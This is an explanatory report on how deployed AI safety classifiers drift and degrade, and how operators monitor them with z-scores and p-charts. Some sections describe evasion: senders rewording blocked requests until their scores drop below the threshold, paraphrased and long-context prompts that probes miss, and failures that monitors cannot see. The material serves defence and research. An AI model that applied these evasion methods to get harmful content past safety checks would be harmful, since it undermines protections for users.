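# Detector drift in deployed AI safety classifiers: how it arises, how it is monitored statistically, and what monitoring misses

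## What does it mean for a safety classifier to drift?

A safety classifier, or detector, is a model that scores text for harm. Companies that run chatbots use detectors to screen what people type and what the chatbot answers, and websites use them on comments and posts. Detector drift is a change over time in a detector's accuracy, or in the inputs and scores it works with. Engineers test a detector on collected examples before release, then run it for months on text that nobody has checked. This practice assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones used for calibration, as Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. When that assumption fails, the detector keeps returning scores, but it may be wrong far more often than its makers believe.

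### One message through a detector

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that copies the saved passwords off a colleague's laptop. The detector turns the text into numbers, computes a score from them, say 0.83, and compares the score with a threshold, say 0.70. The score is higher, so the detector flags the message, and the application blocks it or hands it to a reviewer. With a score of 0.65 the message would have passed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the rule for detectors that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

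flag = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, otherwise 0

X stands for the numbers that represent the text, f for the detector's raw output, b for a constant, σ for a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ for the threshold. Training sets f and b. The threshold is a separate choice, since a lower one catches more harm but also stops more harmless users. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the most weight on flags of ordinary harmless traffic.

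Traffic means the stream of items that a deployed detector scores. An item can be a single comment, a prompt, or a prompt together with the chatbot's response, as in the set-up that *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes.

Several kinds of detector are in use, and some leave more data for monitoring than others. Toxicity filters are small models that return a score for each text. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that its score, between 0 and 1, does not correspond to any real-world quantity. Jigsaw normalised the score against a set of texts that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score on a real website are toxic. Researchers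 who used the API mostly chose their thresholds ad hoc. The last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned specifically to judge safety. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced one that classifies both prompts and responses against a list of harm categories in its instructions. Its successor, Llama-Guard-3, generates its verdict as text. Sandoval and Topcu read that verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which gives them a numerical score as well as a yes or no.

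A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the chatbot's internal state, the vectors of numbers the chatbot already computes while processing a message. Because it reuses those vectors, it adds little to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job. They compare probes with a general language model used as a judge, which receives the message with a fixed instruction and answers whether the message is harmful. In their set-up, the judge returns a decision without a score or a threshold, so someone monitoring it has only its yes-or-no answers to work with.

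Operators also chain detectors. In the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system as a whole refuses 0.05% of traffic.

### Ten thousand messages

Four rates describe how a detector is doing. An invented day of 10,000 messages is enough to define them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
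|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 110 | 9,790 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful messages the detector flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, 110 of 9,900, or about 1.1%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags, 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

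Only the flag rate can be calculated from the detector's logs alone. Calculating the other three requires the rows of the table, and filling in those rows requires someone who knows which messages were harmful.

Because harm is rare in this example, more than half of the 200 flags are mistakes, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one in ninety harmless messages. Overall, 98.8% of its decisions are correct, but a detector that flagged nothing would be correct 99% of the time. "Accuracy" is therefore best understood loosely, as shorthand for recall and the false-positive rate together.

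### How the data can change

Write x for a text and y for its true label, harmful or harmless. The traffic then has a joint distribution P(x, y), which splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Statisticians name each kind of drift after the factor that changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, gives the usual definitions, which apply readily to moderation.

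In covariate shift, the distribution of texts people send, P(x), changes, but the probability that a given text is harmful, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, users who used to type one-line questions might start pasting in whole documents. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones, so this kind of change can seriously degrade a classifier's performance.

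Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly reports 5%. More people are sick, but their X-rays look the same as those of earlier pneumonia patients. In moderation, the equivalent is a week when twice as many people send threats but the threats are worded as usual.

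Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a fixed classifier's error rates within each class do not change. The classifier's output depends only on x, and within each class x has the same distribution as before. In the example, 200 harmful messages now arrive instead of 100. The detector catches 180 of them and flags about 109 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The flag rate rises from 2% to 2.9%, while recall stays at 90%. The result requires P(x | y) to stay the same, and an organised campaign with its own phrasing would change it.

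Concept drift means that P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so the same text gets a different true label. This can happen when an innocent word becomes a slur or when the operator changes the rules. Sandoval and Topcu tested a rule that an operator might adopt, under which an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request is itself a violation, even if the response contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one of their two datasets, two detectors whose training had not covered the rule caught these violations about twelve percentage points less often than the kinds their training had covered. An operator who adopted the rule would immediately have a worse detector, even with the same software and users.

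Real changes usually combine these types. Label shift, for example, usually changes P(y | x) too. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in a normal month and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. Terminology also varies between papers, so readers have to check the definitions in each one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. It notes that others call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" or "data drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift". *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls a change in P(x) "feature drift". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a change in prevalence, which Lipton and colleagues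 would call label shift, as a cause of concept drift.

Hinder and colleagues also sort drift by how it unfolds over time. It can be abrupt, or incremental, where the distribution shifts smoothly from old to new. They call drift gradual when old and new data arrive mixed for a while, and reoccurring when an old pattern returns, as seasonal patterns do.

### Traffic, detector, accuracy

Engineers say "the detector has drifted" when the traffic has changed, when the detector or the signal it reads has changed, or when the detector's accuracy has fallen. Each of these can happen without the others.

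Only the traffic changed in the week of threats. The flag rate rose by almost half, but the detector was exactly as good as before. An alarm that week would have reflected a real change in traffic, but not a loss of protection. Experiments can confuse the two as easily as operators do, and Leong is careful to distinguish them. The changed streams in his main benchmark consist mostly of harmful prompts and are compared with a harmless reference, so his detection rates measure how well a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

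The clearest evidence of a change in the detector alone comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). They took a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored with Perspective API before September 2020, and rescored the same prompts with the same service in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but the two counts give 46%.) Jigsaw, which develops the API, had retrained the model in the meantime, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain differences so large. The counts don't show whether the newer model was better or worse. Jigsaw retrains to remove weaknesses and biases, so the drop could reflect an improvement.

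A classifier's scores can shift without any change in its accuracy. If an update halves every score and the operator halves the threshold on the same day, every decision stays the same even though the average score drops by half. A probe's scores can also shift when the probe itself hasn't changed, because an update to the chatbot alters the vectors the probe reads. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that detectors built on such vectors can fail badly after realistic updates.

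Accuracy can also fall when neither the traffic nor the detector changes. Suppose a new clause in the operator's policy makes 40 of the 9,790 harmless messages that passed in the table count as harmful. There are now 140 harmful messages, of which the detector flags 90, so recall has fallen from 90% to 64%. The texts, the scores and the 2% flag rate are all unchanged, so no statistic computed from the texts and scores could reveal the drop.

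Dolin and colleagues, who write about medical prediction models, treat detecting data change and detecting performance loss as separate hypothesis tests. The first test's null hypothesis is that the data have the same distribution before and after deployment, and the second's is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance the user sets in advance. Operators have plenty of unlabelled traffic, which is enough to test for a shift in the inputs alone, but they need true labels to test performance.

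### Why the loss is silent

When a detector passes a harmful message, the message goes through and nobody looks at it again, so the error goes unnoticed, unlike an error in a sales forecast, which shows up when the month's sales come in. Leong gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, where the system raises no error, labels typically do not arrive in real time, and a periodic offline check may find the problem only days or weeks later. Dolin and colleagues describe true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Moderation also has a problem that most fields do not, since, as Pozzobon and colleagues note, reading large amounts of abusive text harms the people who do it.

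Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. Of the 9,800 messages that passed in the table, 10 were harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the passed messages, drawn at random, would find about one, and would have to read many thousands to learn whether the number of misses had doubled. A language model can label faster, and Sandoval and Topcu treated one model's labels as correct, but its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other. They also consider it impractical to run such a model on every item of live traffic.

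Meanwhile, the service appears to work normally. Sandoval and Topcu observe that harmful content a detector misses counts as passed traffic and does not change the number of blocked items. That number does fall when the detector starts missing content it used to catch, but it also falls when there is less harmful content. In the table's example, the flag rate would drop from 2% to 1.6% if recall fell to 50%, or if recall stayed the same and a week had 56 harmful messages instead of 100. The detector's confidence is also a poor guide, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* calls it meaningless under drift. Leong found that some language-model monitors ran out of tokens before producing a verdict, and the surrounding software treated the empty reply as a default score.

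Operators have plenty of scores and flags to monitor, and the statistics for doing so come from industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories devised the control chart in 1924 to separate a production line's ordinary variation from variation with a particular cause worth finding. A monitor that computes z-scores, which express how far a measurement lies from its normal mean in units of its usual spread, applies the same idea to a flag rate. A factory inspector who doubts a part can measure it directly, but a flag rate measures only the detector's output, and measuring the harm itself requires someone to read the messages.

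## Why do deployed detectors degrade, and how fast?

A detector stays fixed after release while its users, their language, and the products and rules around it keep changing. The documented causes of degradation are users adapting to enforcement, changes in language and topic, new products that bring longer inputs, rewritten policies, faults in the surrounding software, and replacement of the underlying model or a hosted service. Their effects on the detector's scores range from large to none.

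### People adapt to enforcement

The request for a password-stealing program in the earlier example scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.70, so the application blocked it. The sender knows that this wording fails and can try another. If a new version scores 0.65, it passes, and the sender can share it with others. As senders repeat this, the scores of harmful messages fall towards the threshold and then below it. Harmless messages score as before, and because they make up nearly all the traffic, the average score hardly moves.

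Kramár and colleagues tested how rewording affects detection by having a language model rewrite each request in a set of cyberattack prompts, then checking that the rewritten requests still drew harmful answers. The probe they chose for further study missed 8.6% of the original requests and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, seemed to make requests easier to detect. The same probe missed only 2.4% of requests worded this way, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks.

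Guard models show similar drops. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts in three forms that its training had not covered. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Every model scored lower on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points, and Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Some of that gap may exist because the models' training data included the public prompts or similar ones. These experiments measure how far a detector's performance falls when a new form of attack arrives, but they include no dates, so operators can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

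### New words, topics and languages

A text classifier learns which words and phrasings were associated with harm in its training data. A slur coined after that data was collected won't appear in it, so a sentence containing the slur may score about the same as the harmless words around it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) names coded language and shifting targets of abuse among the reasons moderation models become less effective. It also cites evidence that these classifiers over-predict toxicity in dialect and in language associated with particular identities. If a website attracts a new community, its detector could therefore start flagging that community's ordinary conversation.

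A harmful topic can be new to a detector even when every word in a request is familiar. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs for business customers. In its example, a bank found that the guard had let through requests for help with gambling. The requests read like normal messages, and the guard's training had never covered the subject. According to Ming and colleagues, such gaps are found mainly through customers.

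A new language can also lower recall. Leong gave 49 harmful prompts to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model serving as a judge, first in English and then in Spanish. It flagged 41 of the English prompts (83.7%) and 31 of the Spanish ones (63.3%). In a smaller test with another model, recall fell more for prompts that named violence or used slurs than for ambiguous ones. Part of the English recall might therefore have depended on particular words, but the samples are too small to establish this. The drop also varies with the model and the language. A third model's recall fell by about 20 points in Mandarin but only 8 in Arabic.

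### Longer inputs

If a chatbot that used to answer short questions starts accepting entire codebases, a probe trained on short questions has to find one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments).

The effect depends on how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The simplest design takes the average. If m of a prompt's n tokens belong to a harmful request and score a, and the rest score b, then

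average = b + (m/n)(a − b)

In an invented example, a harmful request has m = 50 tokens with an average score of a = 4, the other tokens in the prompt average b = −2, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.9997. The harmful request barely changes the average, so the probe misses it.

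A probe that instead takes the highest token score has the opposite weakness, since it is more likely to falsely flag longer prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold. If token errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, while one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues observed both failures. They built long test prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens for the harmless ones, by surrounding real or expert-written requests with program code. An averaging probe trained on short inputs missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A probe that learns to give some tokens more weight than others missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A third design, which takes the highest score instead of the average, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.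 The same product launch could therefore push one detector's flag rate towards zero and sharply raise another's.

These prompts were synthetic and close to the longest that Gemini accepts, so a shift from questions to ten-page documents should degrade the probes less. The probes failed mainly because of their training data. When Kramár and colleagues also trained the weighting probe on long inputs, it missed only 1.3% of long attacks, though the training cost 22 times as much.

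Harm can also be harder to detect in conversations of several turns, because it may only become clear over the whole exchange. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns, about three times its miss rate on short ones. Its training data had included such conversations, so more varied training data doesn't always solve the problem.

### A rewritten policy

Rewriting a policy causes concept drift, and how much a detector's performance drops depends on the policy its training data followed. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request. The two detectors that did worse on this rule had not learned it in training. WildGuard, the third detector in the experiment, had learned it and caught 91% of violations on the same dataset.

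This was a constructed test, in which a language model decided what counted as a violation. A policy can also become looser, which turns some correct flags into false positives. Either way, the operator knows the date of the change and can label a fresh sample under the new rules before they take effect.

### Faults in the pipeline

A deployed detector relies on other programs to send it the message, limit the length of its reply, read the reply and turn it into a numerical score. A fault in any of these programs changes the scores even though the detector is working as before.

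Leong found such a fault in his own experiment, which screened 35 language models as judges. He told each model to rate the safety risk of a text from 0.0 to 1.0 and reply with only a number, so he limited replies to 16 tokens. Of the 31 models in his main comparison, 12 appeared to give every text a score of about 1.0, including the harmless ones. The main cause was the token limit, although Leong first suspected a side effect of training on human feedback. Several of the 12 were reasoning models, which produce hidden working before they answer, and this working counts towards the limit. They used up all 16 tokens before they got to the number and returned an empty reply, which Leong's software recorded as 1.0, the most dangerous score.

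He then tested the fault directly on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-pro, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores respectively, and those scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

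For o3, Leong also varied the limit and fitted a curve:

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T is the token limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half the replies contain a valid score, and k is the steepness of the curve. T₅₀ was 46 tokens (95% confidence interval 41 to 51) for simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens (104 to 129) for harmful prompts with machine-generated attack text attached.

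At a limit of 80 tokens, the fitted curve predicts valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, but Leong measured valid scores for only about 13% of the harmful ones. An engineer who tested that limit only on everyday questions would wrongly conclude that it worked. The two sets of prompts differed in length and content, so the experiment can't show that harmfulness itself uses up the tokens. The curves come from one model with one scoring instruction, and the numbers will differ for newer models.

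What an operator sees depends on the default score. Leong's default was "unsafe", which in a live service would block every user and soon draw complaints. With the opposite default, every harmful message would pass. Leong raises that case only as a hypothetical, but a small version occurred in another research pipeline. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) ran prompts through the language model Mistral and checked its answers for harm. Some jailbreaks nearly filled the model's input limit, so Mistral returned little or nothing, and the pipeline counted the result as harmless.

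Software can also misread a reply that does arrive. Leong's files contained scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Both came from harmless prompts, and his analysis counted each as a false alarm. Faults like these are easy to find if someone checks, because they leave impossible values or many identical scores.

### Nine months of jailbreaks

Measuring how fast a detector degrades requires dated data. Piet and colleagues assembled a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real users of a public chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from sites such as Reddit and Discord.

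The other 3,000 were reconstructed from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The copies yielded 76 usable templates, and Piet and colleagues drew ten at random for each day. Half the time, on average, they selected templates with probability proportional to net votes, to imitate casual users who take whatever is popular. The rest of the time, the probability was proportional to how fast the votes were growing, to imitate enthusiasts who follow the latest trend. They then added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

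One detector, a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on the first month of labelled data and then left unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Suppose a service receives 100 jailbreaks among 10,000 messages a day. The detector would go from missing one every five days to missing five or six a day. Its daily flags would drop from about 110 to about 104, but a count of that size varies by around ten from chance alone, so an operator watching it would probably not notice the drop.

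Piet and colleagues also tested whether a detector can keep up through self-training, or learning from its own output. Each week the current detector labels that week's prompts, and a new detector trains on all the labels so far as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
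|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With a month of labelled data to start from, self-training did as well as having people label everything, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label each week's batch almost perfectly. With only a week of labelled data, the detector made more mistakes early on and then trained on them. Retraining monthly from that start was barely better than not retraining. At a looser false-positive rate of 1%, even weekly self-training missed slightly more jailbreaks than not retraining (2.5% against 2.0%).

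Self-training also failed on kinds of attack the detector had never seen. Piet and colleagues tested two types of machine-generated attack that do not occur in the 2023 data, and the self-trained detector caught 9% of one type and 12% of the other. For such cases they built a second tool, which they call active monitoring. It takes a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request in it with ten others, and counts the kinds of harm in the new answers. A prompt that produces at least five kinds counts as a jailbreak, regardless of its wording. This tool caught 40% and 59% of the two unseen types. On the 2023 jailbreaks it caught 81.5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which was worse than the self-trained detector.

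The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% comes from a single run, and ten repetitions of the whole-period test gave the unchanged detector an uncertainty of two percentage points either way. Most of the jailbreaks are sampled from 76 templates, with votes on a website standing in for use, so the sampling rules partly determine how fast the mix changes. The same templates recur for months, which probably makes self-training look easier than it would be on live traffic. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. Real attackers who probe a detector would presumably degrade it faster. The study is good evidence that decay on hand-written jailbreaks took months in 2023, but it only weakly supports any particular rate today.

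Later work has addressed the problem more often than it has repeated the measurement. Sandoval and Topcu cite the study for the claim that shifting traffic degrades a detector's verdicts, but they simulate the shift by injecting a category of harm into otherwise steady traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also starts from the observation that jailbreaks evolve. It discusses a self-training detector and an active monitor of this design, but its benchmark does not include them, so it does not claim to outperform them. A collection of dated jailbreaks from 2025 or 2026 would be more useful than another method, since attackers can now use language models to write them.

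### Hate speech across the years

Hate-speech researchers have worked with data of known date for longer. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, reports that studies from 2020 and 2022 consistently found sharp drops in performance when classifiers were applied to data far in time from their training data. Those studies used older kinds of model. *Hatevolution* (2025) says the same of the earlier literature in general, and tests 20 large language models under two scenarios of language change. Xin and colleagues also trained on earlier comments and tested on later ones.

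*ParsHate* (2026) measures hate speech detection on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 using macro-F1, which averages performance on the hateful and non-hateful classes. A perfect model scores 100, and guessing on balanced data scores about 50. A leading model trained on a separate Persian dataset scored above 88 on tweets from 2020 to 2022, the years closest to its training data. On tweets from 2013 to 2015, it scored between the mid-50s and the mid-60s, not far above guessing.

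The classifier was trained on recent data and tested on older tweets, the reverse of what a deployed detector faces. Older tweets may be harder for reasons unrelated to language change, such as a different mix of topics or fewer examples. Still, training on tweets from all the years reduced the loss in performance, which is consistent with the time gap being part of the cause. The result suggests that several years of change can severely degrade a hate-speech classifier. It doesn't show whether performance declines steadily or drops sharply within a few months, which an operator would need to know to decide how often to check the classifier.

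### What developers report

Data from live systems should be the best evidence of how fast detectors degrade, but this report has no developer's figure for a deployed detector's monthly decay. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic, with personal information removed. They used harmless prompts from one Google product in training and tested on prompts from another, where their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of the short prompts. They compared products and did not track the probe over time, so their result doesn't show how fast it degrades.

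Ming and colleagues come closer by counting new threats. Over two months starting in April 2026, Sangfor's automated update system dealt with 15 new threat scenarios, or about one every four days, 14 of them without engineers taking over. When staff did the work by hand, they managed three or four a month. The count therefore depends on how many threats the company can handle as well as how many appear, and it doesn't measure how much harm got through in the meantime. Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, and the system is its product.

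An automated update took 16 to 24 hours. Updating by hand took 40 to 90 hours of work, which in practice meant a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. At this company, new gaps were discovered about twice as fast as staff had been able to close them by hand. A detector that nobody updates would accumulate these gaps, even if each one affected only a small share of traffic.

### Sudden or gradual

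These speeds differ so much that no single checking schedule suits every cause. A weekly check is frequent enough for slang but far too infrequent for a sudden change to a token limit. The last column of the table below is an inference from the mechanisms described above, because no single experiment here compares all the causes.

| Cause | Sudden or gradual | Measurement likely to move first |
|---|---|---|
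| People adapt to enforcement | Gradual as a wording spreads, sudden when a new technique appears | Scores of harmful messages, which slide towards the threshold. With a new technique, only recall on labelled samples |
| New words and topics | Usually gradual, sudden after a major news event | Word frequencies in the traffic, then recall or the false-positive rate |
| New languages | Sudden at a launch in a new country, otherwise gradual | Share of traffic in each language |
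| Longer or multi-turn inputs | Sudden, on the day of a product launch | Input length, then the flag rate among long inputs, in either direction |
| Rewritten policy | Sudden, on a date the operator knows | Agreement with labels made under the new rules. Texts, scores and flag rate stay the same |
| Pipeline fault | Sudden | Share of empty or invalid replies, or a pile of scores at one default value |
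| Replaced model or hosted service | Sudden | Scores on a fixed set of test items |

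## How does a z-score monitor work?

A z-score monitor compares a measurement of today's traffic with the same measurement over a period the operator considers normal. It raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, divides the work into two phases. In Phase I, engineers compute limits from past data, investigate any points outside them, discard the faulty ones and recompute the limits. In Phase II, they compare new data with those limits as it arrives.

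### Building the monitor

The operator starts by choosing what to measure. The obvious choices are the mean score and the flag rate, which depend on both the detector and the traffic. Tracking the share of messages with a missing or invalid score would have exposed the token-limit fault in Leong's experiment. Input length and the share of messages in each language depend only on the traffic, so they help trace the cause of an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds human corrections and subgroup error rates to the list. These come closer to measuring accuracy, but they require people to supply corrections or labels.

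The operator next chooses a reference window, such as four weeks of traffic with no known faults, and calculates the measurement's mean and spread over it. These values define what is normal, even if the detector was performing poorly at the time. NIST warns that a process within its limits is predictable, but its average level may still be unacceptable. A detector that missed half of all harmful messages during the reference window could keep missing half of them for years without triggering an alarm. It therefore makes sense to check the detector against labelled examples when setting up the window.

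For each new batch, such as a day's messages, the monitor computes z and raises an alarm if it is above 3 or below -3, the customary limits. The operator decides in advance who receives the alarm and what that person checks first. NIST calls this an out-of-control action plan and suggests a flowchart for each process. An alarm about a jump in missing scores should go to the engineers who maintain the software, and one about a jump in the flag rate should go to someone who can read a sample of the flagged messages.

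### One message and ten thousand

A z-score can describe a single message or a whole batch, and the two versions answer different questions. Write μ for the mean score in the reference window and σ for the standard deviation of individual scores. For one message with score x,

z = (x − μ) / σ

For a batch of n messages with mean score x̄,

z = (x̄ − μ) / (σ / √n)

The denominator in the second formula is the standard error, the amount by which the mean score of n messages typically varies by chance. It shrinks as n grows because high and low scores partly cancel out.

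Suppose the scores in the reference window have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The request for a password-stealing program scored 0.83, so its z is 0.75 / 0.15 = 5. The message is unusual, but that isn't evidence that anything has changed, since the detector exists to find such messages. If a day's 10,000 messages have a mean score of 0.084, the standard error is 0.15 / 100 = 0.0015 and z is 0.004 / 0.0015 ≈ 2.7. A difference of 0.004 is large enough to be suspicious in the average of 10,000 messages, though it would mean nothing for one message.

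Item-level z-scores also make poor alarms because detector scores don't follow a normal distribution. Most messages score near zero and a few score near one. With a threshold of 0.70, every flagged message in this example has a z-score above 4.1. A normal distribution would produce such a value about twice in 100,000 messages, but this detector produces 200 a day in ordinary traffic. The mean of a large batch follows a normal distribution much more closely than individual scores do, so the batch z-score is better to monitor.

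### Monitoring the flag rate

A flag is either there or not, so the only thing to average is a column of ones and zeros. Such a column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of ones. With p as the reference flag rate and p̂ as the flag rate of the new batch, the formula becomes

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Quality engineers call this kind of chart a p-chart. It assumes that every message has the same probability of being flagged, independently of the others, so the number of flags follows a binomial distribution.

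With a reference flag rate of 2% and 10,000 messages a day, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. Limits three standard errors above and below the reference rate, usually called three-sigma limits, are 1.58% and 2.42%, or 158 and 242 flags a day. A day with a flag rate of 2.5% has z = 0.5 / 0.14 = 3.57 and sets off the alarm.

The same day might look like this across five measurements. All the numbers are invented.

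| Measurement | Reference | Today | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.0015 | 2.7 |
| Flag rate | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.14 points | 3.6 |
| Missing scores | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03 points | 0.6 |
| Mean length in tokens | 400 | 412 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Messages in Spanish | 5.0% | 6.1% | 0.22 points | 5.0 |

The flag rate and the share of Spanish messages both set off alarms. An engineer would probably start by reading flagged messages in Spanish and could put off looking for a software fault.

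The z-score depends heavily on the number of messages. With a million messages a day, the standard error falls to 0.014 points, and a flag rate of 2.05% gives the same z of 3.57 as 2.5% did before. The evidence of a change is equally strong, but the change is ten times smaller. An operator of a large service should also set a minimum change worth investigating, for example 0.2 points, and send an alarm only when both the z-score and the change exceed their thresholds.

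A small service has the opposite problem. At 1,000 messages a day the limits are about 0.7% and 3.3%, so the flag rate could rise by half without an alarm. To place the limit at a distance d from the reference rate, a batch needs

n = 9p(1 − p) / d²

messages. For a change of 0.1 points from 2%, that is about 176,000. Even then a real change of that size would cross the limit only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured rate to either side of the true one. Collecting 176,000 messages would take the smaller service nearly half a year.

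This chart can take months to detect a fall in recall, and it can raise an alarm when the detector is working as well as ever. In the table of 10,000 messages used to define recall, the detector flagged 90 of 100 harmful messages and 110 harmless ones. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, the detector flags 160 messages on an average day, and z is −2.86, just inside the limit. Random variation puts the count below the lower limit of 158 on about four days in ten, so an alarm should come within a few days. If recall falls only to 80%, the average count is 190, z is −0.7, and the chart takes about four months, on average, to raise an alarm. In the week when the number of threats doubled and the detector worked as well as before, z is 6.4 and the chart raises an alarm on the first day.

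### The cost in false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing the monitor is meant to detect has changed. Under a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard errors from the mean, so a monitor with three-sigma limits raises a false alarm about once every 370 checks (1 / 0.0027). That is about once a year for a daily check and once every 15 days for an hourly check.

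The threshold of three standard deviations is a convention. NIST calls the underlying risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and says the choice depends on how much risk quality-control managers are willing to take. It also notes that British statisticians tend to choose the probability first and calculate the limits from it.

Hourly checks have a second drawback. A service with 10,000 messages a day gets about 417 an hour, with an average of eight flags. Three standard errors below eight is less than zero, so an hourly chart could raise an alarm about a burst of flags but never about a drop. A detector that has started missing harm would usually flag fewer messages, so the hourly chart would not catch that failure.

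False alarms also multiply with the number of measurements. If k independent measurements each have a false-alarm probability α per check, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With 50 independent measurements a day and α = 0.0027, the chance of at least one false alarm is 12.6%, or about one day in eight. An operator who monitors five measurements in each of ten languages has 50.

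The usual correction is to widen each limit. Leong describes two ways to do this, though his main benchmark monitored a single statistic and needed neither. The Šidák correction solves the formula above for α and assumes that the statistics are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall probability of a false alarm by k and works even if the statistics are dependent. With 50 measurements and an overall probability of 0.27% per day, Bonferroni moves the limit from 3 to about 4.04 standard errors. On the example service, the flag rate would have to reach 2.57% instead of 2.42% to trigger an alarm.

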